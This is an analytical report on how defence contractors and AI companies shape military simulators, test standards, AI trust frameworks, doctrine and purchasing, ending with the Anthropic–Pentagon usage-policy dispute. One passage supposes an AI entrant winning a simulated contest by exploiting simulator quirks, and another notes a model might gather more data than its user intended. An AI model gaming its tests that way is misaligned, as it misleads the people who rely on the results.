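### Was government ownership worth it?

The government's simulator arrived six years late, partly because of the transfer. Engineers had to rebuild a simulated battlefield that already worked and adapt Lockheed's models to it. But VSim was also far behind schedule, and the shortage of flight-test comparisons would have caused problems whoever owned the simulator. Nobody knows when Lockheed would have finished VSim or how much it would have cost.

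In return, the Pentagon got a test it could not have run in the open air. DOT&E's *2024 Annual Report* says the simulator made adequate testing of the F-35 possible by allowing realistic scenarios with dense enemy defences. The director also writes that the operational test office championed the simulator's development. It did, but it had opposed the 2015 decision to hand the simulator to the government team.

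Other programmes can use the simulator too, because the government owns the interfaces and can connect models from competing companies without showing one company another's secrets. A simulator owned by Lockheed would have been much less attractive to Boeing or Anduril for testing an aircraft. The Air Force is setting up a second site in Nevada with up to 12 cockpits for the F-35 and four for the F-22, another Lockheed fighter.

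Owning the simulator was probably worthwhile, but the Pentagon made it more expensive by letting Lockheed build for four years and then starting again. The programme office could have chosen the government-led plan in 2011. It could also have settled its rights to the aircraft model in the original contract, when Lockheed had more reason to agree. Even then, somebody would have had to pay for flight tests and simulator updates.

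### Test arenas and digital twins for AI

Lockheed Martin also runs a simulated arena for testing AI, called AI Fight Club. Such an arena can help small companies that cannot afford a detailed combat simulator. If the host enters its own AI, however, its engineers may have trained it in the same simulator for years, while rivals are new to the simulator's quirks. Giving everyone equal access to practice would reduce that advantage, but the winner might still be exploiting those quirks rather than fighting well. The military would therefore still need to fly the best entries against real aircraft before treating the ranking as evidence.

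The Pentagon has its own simulation project for AI, Ender's Foundry. Such a project's independence from sellers depends less on government sponsorship than on who builds the sensor and enemy models, whether the government can inspect and change them, and whether the same models are used both to train the AI and to test it. The F-35's simulator, for example, belongs to the government but still relies on Lockheed for its central model.

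In its December 2025 audit of test policy, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, said military testers should rely more on contractors' digital twins. A digital twin is a virtual copy of a product that engineers update to match the real one. GAO argued that leading commercial companies develop products faster because they test new designs on twins, find faults early and repeat the cycle. It also wants testers to help write each programme's purchasing strategy so that the contract gives them access to the twins.

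Neither of the Pentagon's two main testing policies specifies whether testers should have access to digital twins. Officials at nearly half the programmes GAO examined had not asked testers for advice on the purchasing strategy. Air Force testers, who depend on purchasing officials to obtain models and data through the contract, said negotiations with the contractor had sometimes taken an extra year. The purchasing strategy for the T-7A training jet did not describe timely access to the contractor's test data and digital model.

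The Pentagon agreed that testers should be consulted, but replied that its testing policies did not govern purchasing strategies. The under secretary in charge of acquisition would first have to change a different policy, and the Navy also decided to wait for that change. The Pentagon asked GAO to estimate the costs and savings of its proposals, but GAO left this to the department. The missing estimate matters because Air Force and Navy officials said that some programmes could not easily afford digital tools and that testers have no money of their own to buy them. Those testers may have little choice but to use whatever the seller provides.

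GAO's comparison with commercial companies has a weakness. A carmaker whose twin overstates a car's performance pays for the recalls itself, so it has a strong reason to make the twin accurate. A defence contractor may use the twin to sell the product and leave the military to find the faults. Testers with access to the twin can look for such errors, but they also need their own field data.

The F-35 programme office planned to cut flight testing of new software by relying more on Lockheed's laboratories and simulations. According to DOT&E, the plan had not worked by 2021 because those facilities could not reproduce realistic flight conditions or the number and complexity of targets. Airforce Technology reports that GAO nonetheless advised the programme in 2025 to make more use of digital models and twins. That advice is compatible with DOT&E's finding if the twins help engineers find faults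 sooner, but not if the programme uses them to justify flying less before anyone has validated them.

### When the simulator is the product

Simulation companies also sell training, which should be judged by whether practice in the simulator makes people better at the real task. The cheapest measure is a questionnaire. Trainees can say whether the equipment worked and the lesson made sense, but they are poor judges of how they would perform in combat, and they may prefer an exciting simulator to a useful one.

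Scores inside the simulator are more objective, but they may show only that trainees have got better at using the simulator. If the simulated enemy always turns right when attacked, pilots will learn to expect this and their scores will rise, but the habit could get them killed against a real opponent. The company that makes the simulator may also supply the software that records and scores each session, in which case it chooses which actions count as good performance.

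The better measure is transfer, which is how much the practice helps with the real task. Suppose student pilots normally need 20 hours in an aircraft to reach a set standard. A second group, chosen at random, first spends 10 hours in a simulator and then needs only 14 hours in the aircraft. The 10 simulator hours save six flying hours, so the transfer effectiveness ratio is 6 ÷ 10, or 0.6. On cost alone, the simulator is worthwhile if an hour in it costs less than 60% as much as an hour in the aircraft.

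The ratio usually changes with the amount of practice. If another 10 simulator hours save only two more flying hours, the ratio for that second block is 0.2, although the average over all 20 hours is 0.4. A seller could quote the average, or the first block alone, to justify a purchase whose later hours are poor value. Research on pilot training has generally found that simulators save flying time, but that the savings vary widely between tasks and shrink with each additional hour.

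Those findings are harder to apply to products that teach judgement in battle. An instructor can grade a landing without knowing which group the student came from, but researchers cannot compare how two groups of officers perform in the same war. Large exercises are the nearest substitute, and they need good instruments. According to DOT&E, F-35 testers collected data at training exercises in Alaska and off the Pacific coast without the equipment that tracks and scores simulated combat, which limited the data's usefulness.

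Errors can also pass between training and testing. In July 2015 the Air Force's Air Combat Command flew practice attacks in Lockheed's unfinished VSim, partly to inform the F-35's tactics manual. Validation problems prevented a detailed analysis of results such as how close pilots could get before they had to turn back. The command was right to leave those distances out of the manual. Pilots would have learned them, and later testers would have assessed the aircraft using tactics that came from its maker's unvalidated simulator.

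### Standards for connecting simulators

Armed forces often want simulators from several makers to work together in one simulated battle. The Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization, whose participants come from industry, armed forces and universities, develops standards for this. Engineers from simulation companies join its working groups, where they propose, draft and comment on standards. Their employers benefit when customers can combine products, and a company whose existing format becomes the standard also saves the cost of rewriting its software, while its rivals may have to rewrite theirs.

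Two standards for connecting simulators are especially common. Distributed Interactive Simulation (DIS) defines the messages that simulators send one another, for example to report a truck's type, position and speed. High Level Architecture (HLA) sets rules for how simulators join a shared exercise, agree on a description of their data and exchange it. Shared standards like these make it easier for a buyer to replace one company's simulator with another's, which can make the buyer less dependent on a single seller.

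But a message can follow the standard while reporting a truck that drives through a swamp at 90 kilometres an hour. Two simulators can also exchange valid messages but represent the terrain differently, so that a tank is hidden behind a hill in one and exposed in the other. The crew using the second simulator will lose through no fault of its own. The F-35's simulator had software for connecting through both DIS and HLA by 2018, according to Smith, five years before anyone accredited it for the operational test.

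A standard for realism is much harder to write, because how accurate a simulator must be depends on its use. The organisation has published guidance on how to carry out verification and validation, but users cannot tell from such guidance whether a 30 per cent error in a camera's range is acceptable. According to GAO, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the department lacks common standards even for representing environments and systems digitally. A seller can therefore truthfully advertise a simulator as compliant with recognised standards even if no one has compared its sensors with real ones.

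## How do companies take part in writing technical standards and trust frameworks?

Working groups that include simulation companies write the standards for connecting simulators, and similar committees write many other technical standards that armed forces use. A company that helps write a standard can affect how the military tests every product the standard covers, including rivals' products. This is usually proper, because standards bodies invite companies to join and few people outside those companies may have built the equipment.

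### From an empty page to a legal requirement

In 2019 SAE International, an engineering society, and EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation equipment, formed a joint committee (G-34 at SAE, WG-114 at EUROCAE) to write a standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic control. SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), named after the draft's reference numbers, lists industry, public authorities and universities as contributors. These contributors first agreed on what existing standards could not handle. For instance, engineers normally trace the source code of aviation software to the requirements behind it, but they cannot do this with what a model has learned.

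Subgroups then wrote the draft. SAE's first ballot on it closed in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. That August, EUROCAE opened the draft to outside comment for 45 days, and its *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited non-members to register. The committee hoped to publish in June 2026, but its web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives a target of 31 December. Employers generally pay for their staff's time on such committees. An aircraft maker can keep an engineer on one for seven years, which few universities or charities could afford.

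The European Union's civilian AI standards come from a committee called JTC 21, which experts join through their national standards bodies. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, reports that members pay a fee to the national body and that a company with branches in several countries can join several of these bodies. Drafting often starts with a blank page and an open call for contributions. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant in standard-setting, told the group that companies submit their own internal policies. The closer the standard is to a company's policy, the easier it is for that company to comply.

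The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) explains that anyone with an interest can comment later, during a public enquiry, without belonging to a national body. By then, however, the companies' policies may already have determined which problems the draft covers.

A published standard is voluntary until somebody with authority refers to it. If a contract cites it, the seller has to follow it. A regulator can also accept it as a "means of compliance", which means a company that follows it has met the corresponding rule. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), an engineering paper, predicts this for the aviation standard in Europe. A company could still use another method if it persuaded the regulator that the method was good enough. Similarly, under EU product law, a company that follows a "harmonised"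 standard, written at the European Commission's request, can presume that it complies with the law.

### The Pentagon's decision of 1994

The Pentagon once relied heavily on its own specifications and standards. The Department of Defense's *Specifications & Standards* (1994), a memorandum from Defense Secretary William Perry dated 29 June, required buyers to use a performance specification instead, which sets out what a product must do and leaves the design to the seller. If that was not practicable, they had to use a non-government standard. They could use a military standard only as a last resort, with a waiver.

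Perry wanted lower costs and better access to commercial technology. He accepted reports from an industry panel and an internal team, and encouraged officials to work with industry associations to write replacements for military standards. That November, the Department of Defense announced in a press release that it had adopted a batch of standards written by trade associations, industry groups and professional societies, increasing its total by nearly 20 per cent. It also planned to replace its military standards for software development with a commercial one.

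In the memorandum, Perry also told the services to reduce direct oversight by using process controls and non-government standards in place of some testing and inspection. He also limited which of the documents referenced through a contract are binding. Suppose a production contract cites a specification for a drone's camera, the specification cites a software standard, and the software standard cites a test method. The specification and the software standard bind the seller. Unless the contract cites the test method directly, that method is only guidance, and the seller could fulfil the contract without running the test.

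Under a performance specification such as "find nine vehicles in ten", the seller chooses the design but the government still sets the number, so companies do not necessarily gain influence. They gain more when officials fall back on an industry standard, because the company that designed the product may also have helped to write the test method. According to the National Academies, many people read Perry's memorandum as an order to scrap military standards altogether, although he had allowed exceptions. Some of those standards survive, including MIL-STD-882, the Pentagon's standard for system safety.

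### Principles from an advisory board

The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI started as recommendations from the Defense Innovation Board, a panel that advises the defense secretary. In October 2019 the board proposed that military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A supporting document, the board's *AI Principles*, explains who took part.

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the board and gave the task to its science and technology subcommittee. Subcommittee members wrote the text with Heather Roff, an outside expert attached to the board. They consulted people in closed sessions at three universities, and the document lists 38 who attended. Six of them worked for Google, Microsoft, Facebook or OpenAI, and most of the others came from universities and research institutes. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and the International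 Committee of the Red Cross each had someone there.

Some of these people had ties to companies that could expect to sell AI to the military. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic later signed prototype agreements with the Pentagon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had attended the sessions as OpenAI's research director. But the agreements came six years after the sessions, and a principle such as traceability does not obviously favour one seller over another.

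Sellers benefit more from what the principles leave open. To count as reliable, a system needs "an explicit, well-defined domain of use" and testing throughout its life, but the board did not propose an acceptable error rate. It recommended that the under secretary for research and engineering explore how to create benchmarks, including comparisons with human performance. Leaving the rate open was sensible, since one rate could hardly suit both a payroll program and a missile, but it meant that the decisions involving the most money came later, in less public settings.

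### The arms makers' part in Europe

Companies were much more prominent in the writing of the European Defence Agency's white paper *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025). Ten of its 16 named authors worked for companies, including Airbus, Thales, the missile maker MBDA and the Spanish arms maker Indra. The paper grew out of a 2023 workshop with more than 200 participants. Its working group had 42 members, all volunteers, including six from governments or EU bodies. Defence ministries approved the text before publication.

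The European Defence Agency describes the paper as "food for thought". It lists 45 properties that a military AI system might need, from accuracy to recoverability. A buyer would identify a system's risks, link each risk to one or more properties and choose a metric for each. Military staff would then assess the remaining risk before the critical design review, when changes are still fairly cheap. An annex, *Trustworthiness Properties*, recommends that robustness testers "measure delays, errors, deviations, introduce errors and simulate attacks", but somebody else has to decide how many errors are acceptable.

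One of the 45 properties, sovereignty, could have commercial effects. The authors recommend measuring how far military AI depends on software tools such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, which Google and Facebook developed, and keeping a shared database of "sovereign" technologies. European governments have good reasons to worry about foreign suppliers, but the criterion would also help European companies against American ones, and most of the authors came from European companies.

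The paper also proposes a faster way to approve updates, which the approving authorities would help design. In its example, an enemy covers its missile batteries with vegetation overnight, and a model that could find them the day before no longer can. Engineers would have to retrain the model before the next mission, with no time to repeat every test. This is a real military problem, though a shorter approval process would save sellers money too. The paper calls for "product-neutral evaluations" as well, which could embarrass its authors' employers.

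Fateh Kaakai of Thales, who co-wrote the white paper, is also a chair of WG-114, the European half of the aviation committee. The paper takes its engineering process partly from that committee's unpublished draft and partly from the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA. In this "W-shaped" process, engineers design and check the model on ordinary development computers, then install it on the aircraft's hardware and check it again. The draft had therefore influenced military advice before it became a standard. EUROCAE has also signed a technical cooperation arrangement with the NATO directorate that handles aerospace equipment, which gives its work a route into NATO.

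The aviation draft is stricter than the white paper. It covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Aviation grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would not affect safety, and the draft may be used only for level C and below. EUROCAE's *AI in Aviation* (2025) shows that Thales and Airbus employees chair WG-114, but that the committee also includes EASA staff. The first edition leaves out information security and human factors, which separate subgroups have begun to work on. Those are large gaps for any air force adopting the standard, because its enemies will try to hack the software and its pilots will have to decide when to trust it.

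In France, companies and the state worked together on methods for making AI trustworthy. *“Confiance.ai” programme* (2021), a press release, describes a four-year, €45 million project within a government initiative on the security, reliability and certification of AI. The project's founders included Airbus, Naval Group, Safran and Thales, alongside civilian manufacturers and public research institutes. They presented a method and a catalogue of mostly open-source tools in March 2024, according to *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024) by SystemX, the institute that led the project. SystemX said the aim was to maintain French companies' technological leadership.

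Publishing the tools has a clear advantage over keeping them private, because rivals and officials can inspect them. The founders can also earn money from them. ActuIA's *Confiance.ai* reports that Airbus Protect offers regulatory compliance tools and that another founder, Sopra Steria, helps companies apply the methods. A demanding trust framework may therefore suit a large company, which can sell help with the requirements and spread the cost of meeting them over many products. A small competitor may find the same requirements hard to afford.

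Attempts to turn ethical principles into checks are less advanced. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) announced a "user-friendly" standard, due to be finished that year, to help companies and institutions follow international law and NATO's principles. The European white paper praises earlier ethics work for the Future Combat Air System, a European fighter project, but warns that ethics must not become a "tick-box" exercise. It calls for specialists in ethics, engineering and human factors to work out how to test and audit ethical requirements.

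### A headcount from a civilian committee

JTC 21 is a civilian committee, and the EU law it works on, the AI Act, excludes military uses. It is still a useful comparison because somebody has tried to count its members. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who said they took part:

| Background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
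| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The count is incomplete because the committee had more than 200 registered experts, according to the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), and those who advertise their membership online may not be typical of the rest. But the Commission agreed that industry had a majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards.

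Committees look for consensus, so the number of people supporting a position affects the outcome. One anonymous expert told the campaigners about seeing people from seven countries raise their hands to make very similar points, then realising they all had the same line manager. This is one person's recollection, but a consumer advocate who had followed the committee also described employees of one company supporting each other from different national delegations.

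The companies' share of seats matters more if they also judge their own products. Under the AI Act, most makers of high-risk systems can do so. The military and aviation documents differ on this point:

| Document | Numerical pass mark | Who judges the product |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Innovation Board's principles | None | Government; the board wanted the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to check that programmes applied them |
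| European Defence Agency's white paper | None; the buyer chooses metrics | Military staff |
| Aviation draft | Set separately for each system | Aviation regulators |
| Confiance.ai's method | None announced | The company that uses it, unless a customer or regulator steps in |
| JTC 21's civilian standards | The committee's chair says such standards tend to prescribe a process more than a result | Usually the company itself |

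Sellers of military AI therefore have less formal power to approve their own products than many sellers of civilian AI. But if a military buyer has no numerical threshold to enforce and depends on the seller for evidence, its approval may not be much harder to get than self-approval.

### Are AI companies replacing stricter safety limits?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute argue that the lack of agreed limits on risk has let AI companies set their own. They start from the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr held that experts in a democracy should calculate risks, while society decides which risks to accept. He suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Once such a limit exists, engineers can write a safety case, a structured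 argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place.

According to Khlaaf and Myers West, AI companies use established safety terms without keeping their substance. Google DeepMind's safety framework, for example, uses a safety case to help set a target, although a safety case is supposed to show that a system meets an existing target. In other frameworks, companies promise that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or saying how unlikely such an event must be. An official who recognises the terms may assume that a product meets the standards usually associated with them. The researchers also criticise Task Force Lima, the Pentagon's study of generative AI, for examining what models could do in general instead of starting from established safety methods.

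For contrast, they cite safety integrity levels, which engineers use to express how dependable a protective function must be. In an invented example, software has to stop an armed drone when a civilian walks into view. The last column below gives roughly how many trials in a row the software would have to pass to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it qualified for each level.

| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Trials without a failure |
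|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 30 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 300 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 30,000 |

Software with a 1 per cent failure rate would complete 300 trials without failing only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99 to the power of 300). A perfect score on a benchmark of 500 questions would therefore support level 2 at best, and only if the questions were a fair sample of what the drone will meet. Most benchmark scores are well short of perfect. Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that the four commercial models the Pentagon chose in 2025 would probably fail the usual thresholds for critical military systems.

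This is a strong criticism of treating general test scores as evidence of safety. The paper gives weaker support for the claim that AI companies' evaluations are already displacing military limits. Khlaaf and Myers West do not identify a weapons programme that dropped a numerical safety limit for a laboratory's own evaluation, and MIL-STD-882 still exists. AI laboratories are also not alone in avoiding numbers, since the European white paper, written mainly by people from arms makers, research institutes and defence ministries, has no pass marks either.

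Safety limits would also cover only part of what a military needs to know. The white paper distinguishes safety-critical functions, whose failure could kill or injure people by accident, from mission-critical ones, whose failure could lose the mission. Software that overlooks an enemy missile launcher may be safe in the engineers' sense and still get a pilot killed. The Defense Innovation Board suggested comparing software with human analysts. Khlaaf and Myers West reject that comparison as a measure of safety, but it makes more sense for a task like finding launchers. Testers would still have to look at which launchers the software misses, because it may fail in ways that no analyst would.

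Standards bodies can point to limits on sellers' influence over their committees. Members vote on drafts and have to deal with objections, regulators take part, and outsiders can comment. But voting does little for people who are not on the committee, and national delegations are a poor safeguard if one company's employees sit in several of them. A stronger argument for involving companies is that people who have tried to certify an aircraft know which requirements an engineer can check, and there may not be enough of them outside industry to fill a committee. Committee work can also produce strict numbers, since the levels that Khlaaf and Myers West admire come from an engineering standard.

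There is also a case for writing standards that engineers can meet. If a standard requires 30,000 realistic trials and a programme can run only 300, officials may keep useful software from the troops or waive the requirement and learn nothing. The aviation committee instead excluded the most dangerous functions from its first edition, because it has no reliable method yet for showing that machine learning is safe enough for them. A military that needs AI in those functions would find this frustrating, but it would know that it was going beyond the standard.

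### Has a seller weakened a requirement?

No drafting record made public so far appears to show a seller weakening a requirement in any of these documents. The best-documented choice of a softer rule came from concern for the military customer. In a footnote, the Defense Innovation Board explains why it decided against a rule that people must be able to disable the Pentagon's AI systems completely. The Pentagon may already use non-AI weapons that nobody can call back after a certain point, and the board reasoned that a higher bar for AI "could constrain the Department". More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilians had also "cross-examined" the draft, and the board used their comments to avoid compromising "mission effectiveness".

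The lack of evidence against sellers is not very reassuring, because outsiders seldom see the records that would contain it. To look for it, they would need successive drafts, the comments on each, the commenters' employers and the committee's decisions. The European white paper lists the dates of its versions but not what changed between them. JTC 21 keeps minutes and a list of members, but only participants can read them, and the code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who else attended. The European Commission cites data protection and copyright as reasons for the restrictions, and points out that anyone can apply to join through a national body. Someone who joined could find out which company had asked for a change, but could not tell the public.

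Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about this secrecy. The Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* says she asked the Commission for documents. These could provide better evidence about the civilian committee. No similar inquiry is under way into the military documents.

A public authority can still reject a weak standard without knowing who weakened it. The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, did not fit the AI Act, partly because it addresses risks to the organisation using the AI, while the act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights. The Commission assesses JTC 21's standards before they gain legal effect, and EU governments and the European Parliament can object. A defence ministry can likewise refuse to cite a weak standard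 in its contracts, provided it has staff who understand what is missing.

Even a complete set of drafts might not show all of the companies' influence. If the drafting started from a company's internal policy, a stricter requirement may never have been written down, so nobody would have had to argue for removing it.

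## How do companies influence military doctrine and the rules of use?

Testers can learn how to measure a system from technical standards, but they need doctrine to know what troops will use it for, and so what counts as doing the job well. Suppose the vehicle-finding software raises 60 alerts an hour. A single analyst can keep up if doctrine allots one minute to each alert. At five minutes each, the analyst can check only 12 an hour, and the Army will probably reject the software as too noisy. A company whose product raises many alerts would therefore benefit from doctrine that favours quick checks, even if the company had no involvement in the test.

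Rules of use limit what troops may do with a system. They include Pentagon directives, contract terms and the usage policies that AI companies attach to their models. Their wording can also change a test result. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons defined an "unintended engagement" as force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that nobody meant to target. The 2023 version refers to force "against" them. If a drone hit the right missile launcher and the blast killed a passer-by, testers would have counted a failure under the old definition, but might not under the new one. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) reports that human rights experts worry about this reading, and that the Pentagon says it was clarifying the definition, not narrowing it.

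Toh and Ayoub do not link that change to any company, but they argue that technology executives have gained a larger role in policy on buying, testing and overseeing the products they sell. They wrote for the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute that wants stricter limits on military AI. They give good evidence of who holds which post, but weaker evidence of what those people changed.

### Manuals that a contractor drafted

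The best-known precedent, which did not involve AI, dates from around 2000, when Military Professional Resources Inc. (MPRI) drafted US Army field manuals on the use of contractors, including *Contractors on the Battlefield*. MPRI was founded by retired senior officers and sold training and advice to armed forces. The Army's Training and Doctrine Command had hired the company, and the Army issued the manuals as its own doctrine.

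MPRI had a conflict of interest, because it stood to gain if commanders came to rely on contractors. Its staff also knew the subject, which is a legitimate reason to hire the company. The Army's approval gave the manuals their authority, but a reviewing officer is more likely to notice a flawed passage than an omission. Showing that MPRI slanted the text would require comparing its drafts with the published manuals, or with a version written by officers who had no commercial interest.

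AI companies do not appear to have drafted a US field manual in this way. Their executives mostly advise on broader policy, which doctrine writers and testers must then follow.

### The AI commission

In 2018 Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to advise on keeping the American lead in AI. Eric Schmidt, who already chaired the Defense Innovation Board, also chaired the commission. According to Toh and Ayoub, Congress wrote more than 100 of the commission's recommendations into law in 2021, with support from both parties.

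Schmidt used the commission to press for more defence spending and faster adoption of military AI. *The rise of the military-technology complex*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, recounts critics' objections that he was also investing in AI start-ups at the time through his venture capital firm, Innovation Endeavors. This was a conflict of interest, since faster adoption would tend to raise the value of such investments.

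The number of recommendations that became law shows that Congress found the commission useful, but not how many Congress would have adopted anyway, or how many served Schmidt's investments rather than the whole industry or the country. Legislators from both parties were worried about China and had few AI specialists of their own. A respected panel's finished proposals saved them a great deal of work, which is one reason such panels can be influential without anybody behaving improperly.

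At first, the commission did much of its work in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued for access, and a federal judge ruled that the commission had to follow both the freedom of information law and the open-meetings law for advisory committees. Open records let outsiders compare the commission's advice with its chairman's investments, although they do not remove his conflict of interest.

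Investors and companies still have seats on Pentagon advisory panels. In summer 2026 the Pentagon appointed 15 people to its Defense Policy Board, including Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in defence technology, and Theo Wold of Palantir. The frontier AI laboratories also advise the Pentagon under their prototype contracts.

### Executives in uniform and in office

In 2025 the Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, in a new unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, and executives from Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI start-up. Their job is close to that of doctrine writers: they help guide the Army's AI strategy and advise soldiers on using the technology to become more lethal and to understand the battlefield.

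The Army says the four will not be involved in its contracts with private companies. That rule would stop Sankar from helping to choose between Palantir and a rival, but he could still recommend that every division combine its data in one system, which is the kind of product Palantir sells. Toh and Ayoub similarly argue that the executives could increase the use of their companies' technology through their advice, even if they never see a contract. A stricter rule could bar them from advising on any type of product their employers sell, but the Army would then lose much of the knowledge it recruited them for.

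In 2025, the Army combined 75 Palantir contracts into a single agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. There is no public evidence that Sankar had any part in the deal, and the 75 existing contracts suggest that the Army was a committed customer long before it commissioned him.

Other people have moved from the industry into full-time government jobs. Michael Obadal, a former senior director at Anduril, became under secretary of the Army in September 2025 and oversees its business operations and purchasing strategy. Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, co-founded a private equity firm that invests heavily in companies with Pentagon contracts. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, was an executive at Scale AI. Christian Brose moved the other way, from staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee to chief strategy officer at Anduril, as officers once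 left the Army to work for Ford Aerospace.

Obadal said he would give up his remaining Anduril stock and stay out of most matters affecting the company's financial interests. This is better protection than the Army has described for Detachment 201, because it removes a direct financial stake as well as restricting his work. But a purchasing strategy that favours newer companies could help Anduril even if it isn't specifically about the company, and he could hardly do his job without working on such a strategy. He may also sincerely share Anduril's views on how armies should buy weapons. Giving up the stock wouldn't change that, and a president is entitled to appoint people who hold such views.

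### What companies asked for and what the Pentagon did

Companies have also campaigned openly. In October 2024 Sankar published *The Defense Reformation*, an essay in which he blamed American weakness on bureaucracy and the merger of defence firms, and called for speed and deregulation. In a paper on how to "reboot the arsenal of democracy", Anduril urged the Pentagon to buy technology in line with "industry best practices". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that the existing system kept innovative founders out.

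The main purchasing reforms followed in 2025:

| Change | Who had argued for it | What the Pentagon did in 2025 | Earlier origins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other transaction agreements | Schmidt (2018 and 2019), Sankar (2023), Andreessen Horowitz (2025) | Made them one of two default ways to buy software | NASA used them in the 1950s; Congress expanded the Pentagon's powers over them in the 2016 defence act |
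| Buying commercial products first | Palantir, which sued the Army over this in 2016 | Made "commercial solutions openings" the other default | A law from the Clinton years already required it |
| Fewer detailed requirements | Sankar, as part of a general call for less bureaucracy | Began to dismantle JCIDS, the joint requirements process | Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld attacked burdensome processes in 2001 |
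| Less disclosure of costs | Critics who said the paperwork kept new companies out | Promised to apply the disclosure law less often | Congress had raised the contract value that triggers disclosure from $100,000 in 1962 to $10 million |

Companies asked for changes before the Pentagon acted and got much of what they wanted, which is consistent with influence. But every change also had supporters inside government. The Pentagon's use of other transaction agreements rose from about 1,700 awards in 2019 to 7,400 in 2024, before Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth took office. Lauren Dailey, a Pentagon purchasing specialist, had noticed that the 2016 act allowed a successful prototype to go straight into production, and her unit in Silicon Valley built its method around that provision. Officials and executives were also reacting to the same events, especially China's progress and the war in Ukraine.

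Lobbying spending is also inconclusive evidence of companies' influence on policy. In 2025, Palantir spent $4.4 million, roughly double its 2020 figure, and Anduril spent $1.7 million, roughly triple. Lockheed Martin spent $11.7 million and RTX, another large arms maker, spent $10.6 million. If spending alone decided policy, the Pentagon would have had little reason to help the newcomers. But the older companies have benefited too, receiving most of the money from other transaction agreements.

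Better evidence of influence would be a company's wording in a Pentagon directive, or an official's account of changing a decision after a company objected. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists gives an example of access to White House policymaking. David Sacks, an investor in defence technology and former White House adviser on AI, adjusted and then approved an order on government review of new AI models before President Trump signed it. The final version was weaker than an earlier one and asks companies to volunteer their models for review 30 days before release. The order is not specifically military.

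These purchasing reforms affect how the Pentagon evaluates products as well as how fast it buys them. In a commercial solutions opening, officials describe a problem and companies pitch solutions with slides and video demonstrations. The Pentagon then judges each proposal on its merits instead of scoring it against formal criteria set in advance. This suits a buyer who doesn't yet know what is possible. But a company that demonstrates its software on easy footage can influence officials' idea of good software before anyone has written a test. Officials could reduce this risk by asking every company to run its product on the same government footage.

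### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued the Pentagon's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (the administration's name for the Department of Defense). In a section of the memorandum headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. A seller that accepts the clause cannot forbid a military use that the law allows.

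The strategy's emphasis on rapid adoption matches what many companies had asked for, but the "any lawful use" clause takes a right away from sellers. The clause could still help companies that have no objection to military uses, by putting pressure on competitors that do.

The clause settles who may rule out a use, but software can be legal to use and still fail, so the Pentagon has to judge reliability for itself. In 2021 its Defense Innovation Unit gave vendors worksheets with questions based on the Pentagon's ethical principles, such as how they prevented tampering with a model. A review by the unit a year later found that contractors often left out basic details of how their algorithms worked. It also found that the Pentagon lacked the staff and tools to check the answers and was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor". The unit removed the guidelines from its website in 2025.

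### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic is the main exception to the pattern of companies pressing for wider and faster use. US defence and intelligence agencies had used its model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed uses including analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and could not see how the military was using Claude.

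In autumn 2025, while the two sides were discussing Claude's use on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for each:

- **Autonomous weapons.** Claude could not yet do the job reliably, and a mistake could be very grave.
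- **Mass surveillance.** AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to deal with. Claude might also collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

The argument about weapons is clearly about evaluation standards, because the maker had tested its product and judged it not good enough for a particular task. Outsiders would need the test results to check that judgement. The argument about surveillance is mostly about what the law should forbid, and knowing how a model works gives a company no special authority on that question.

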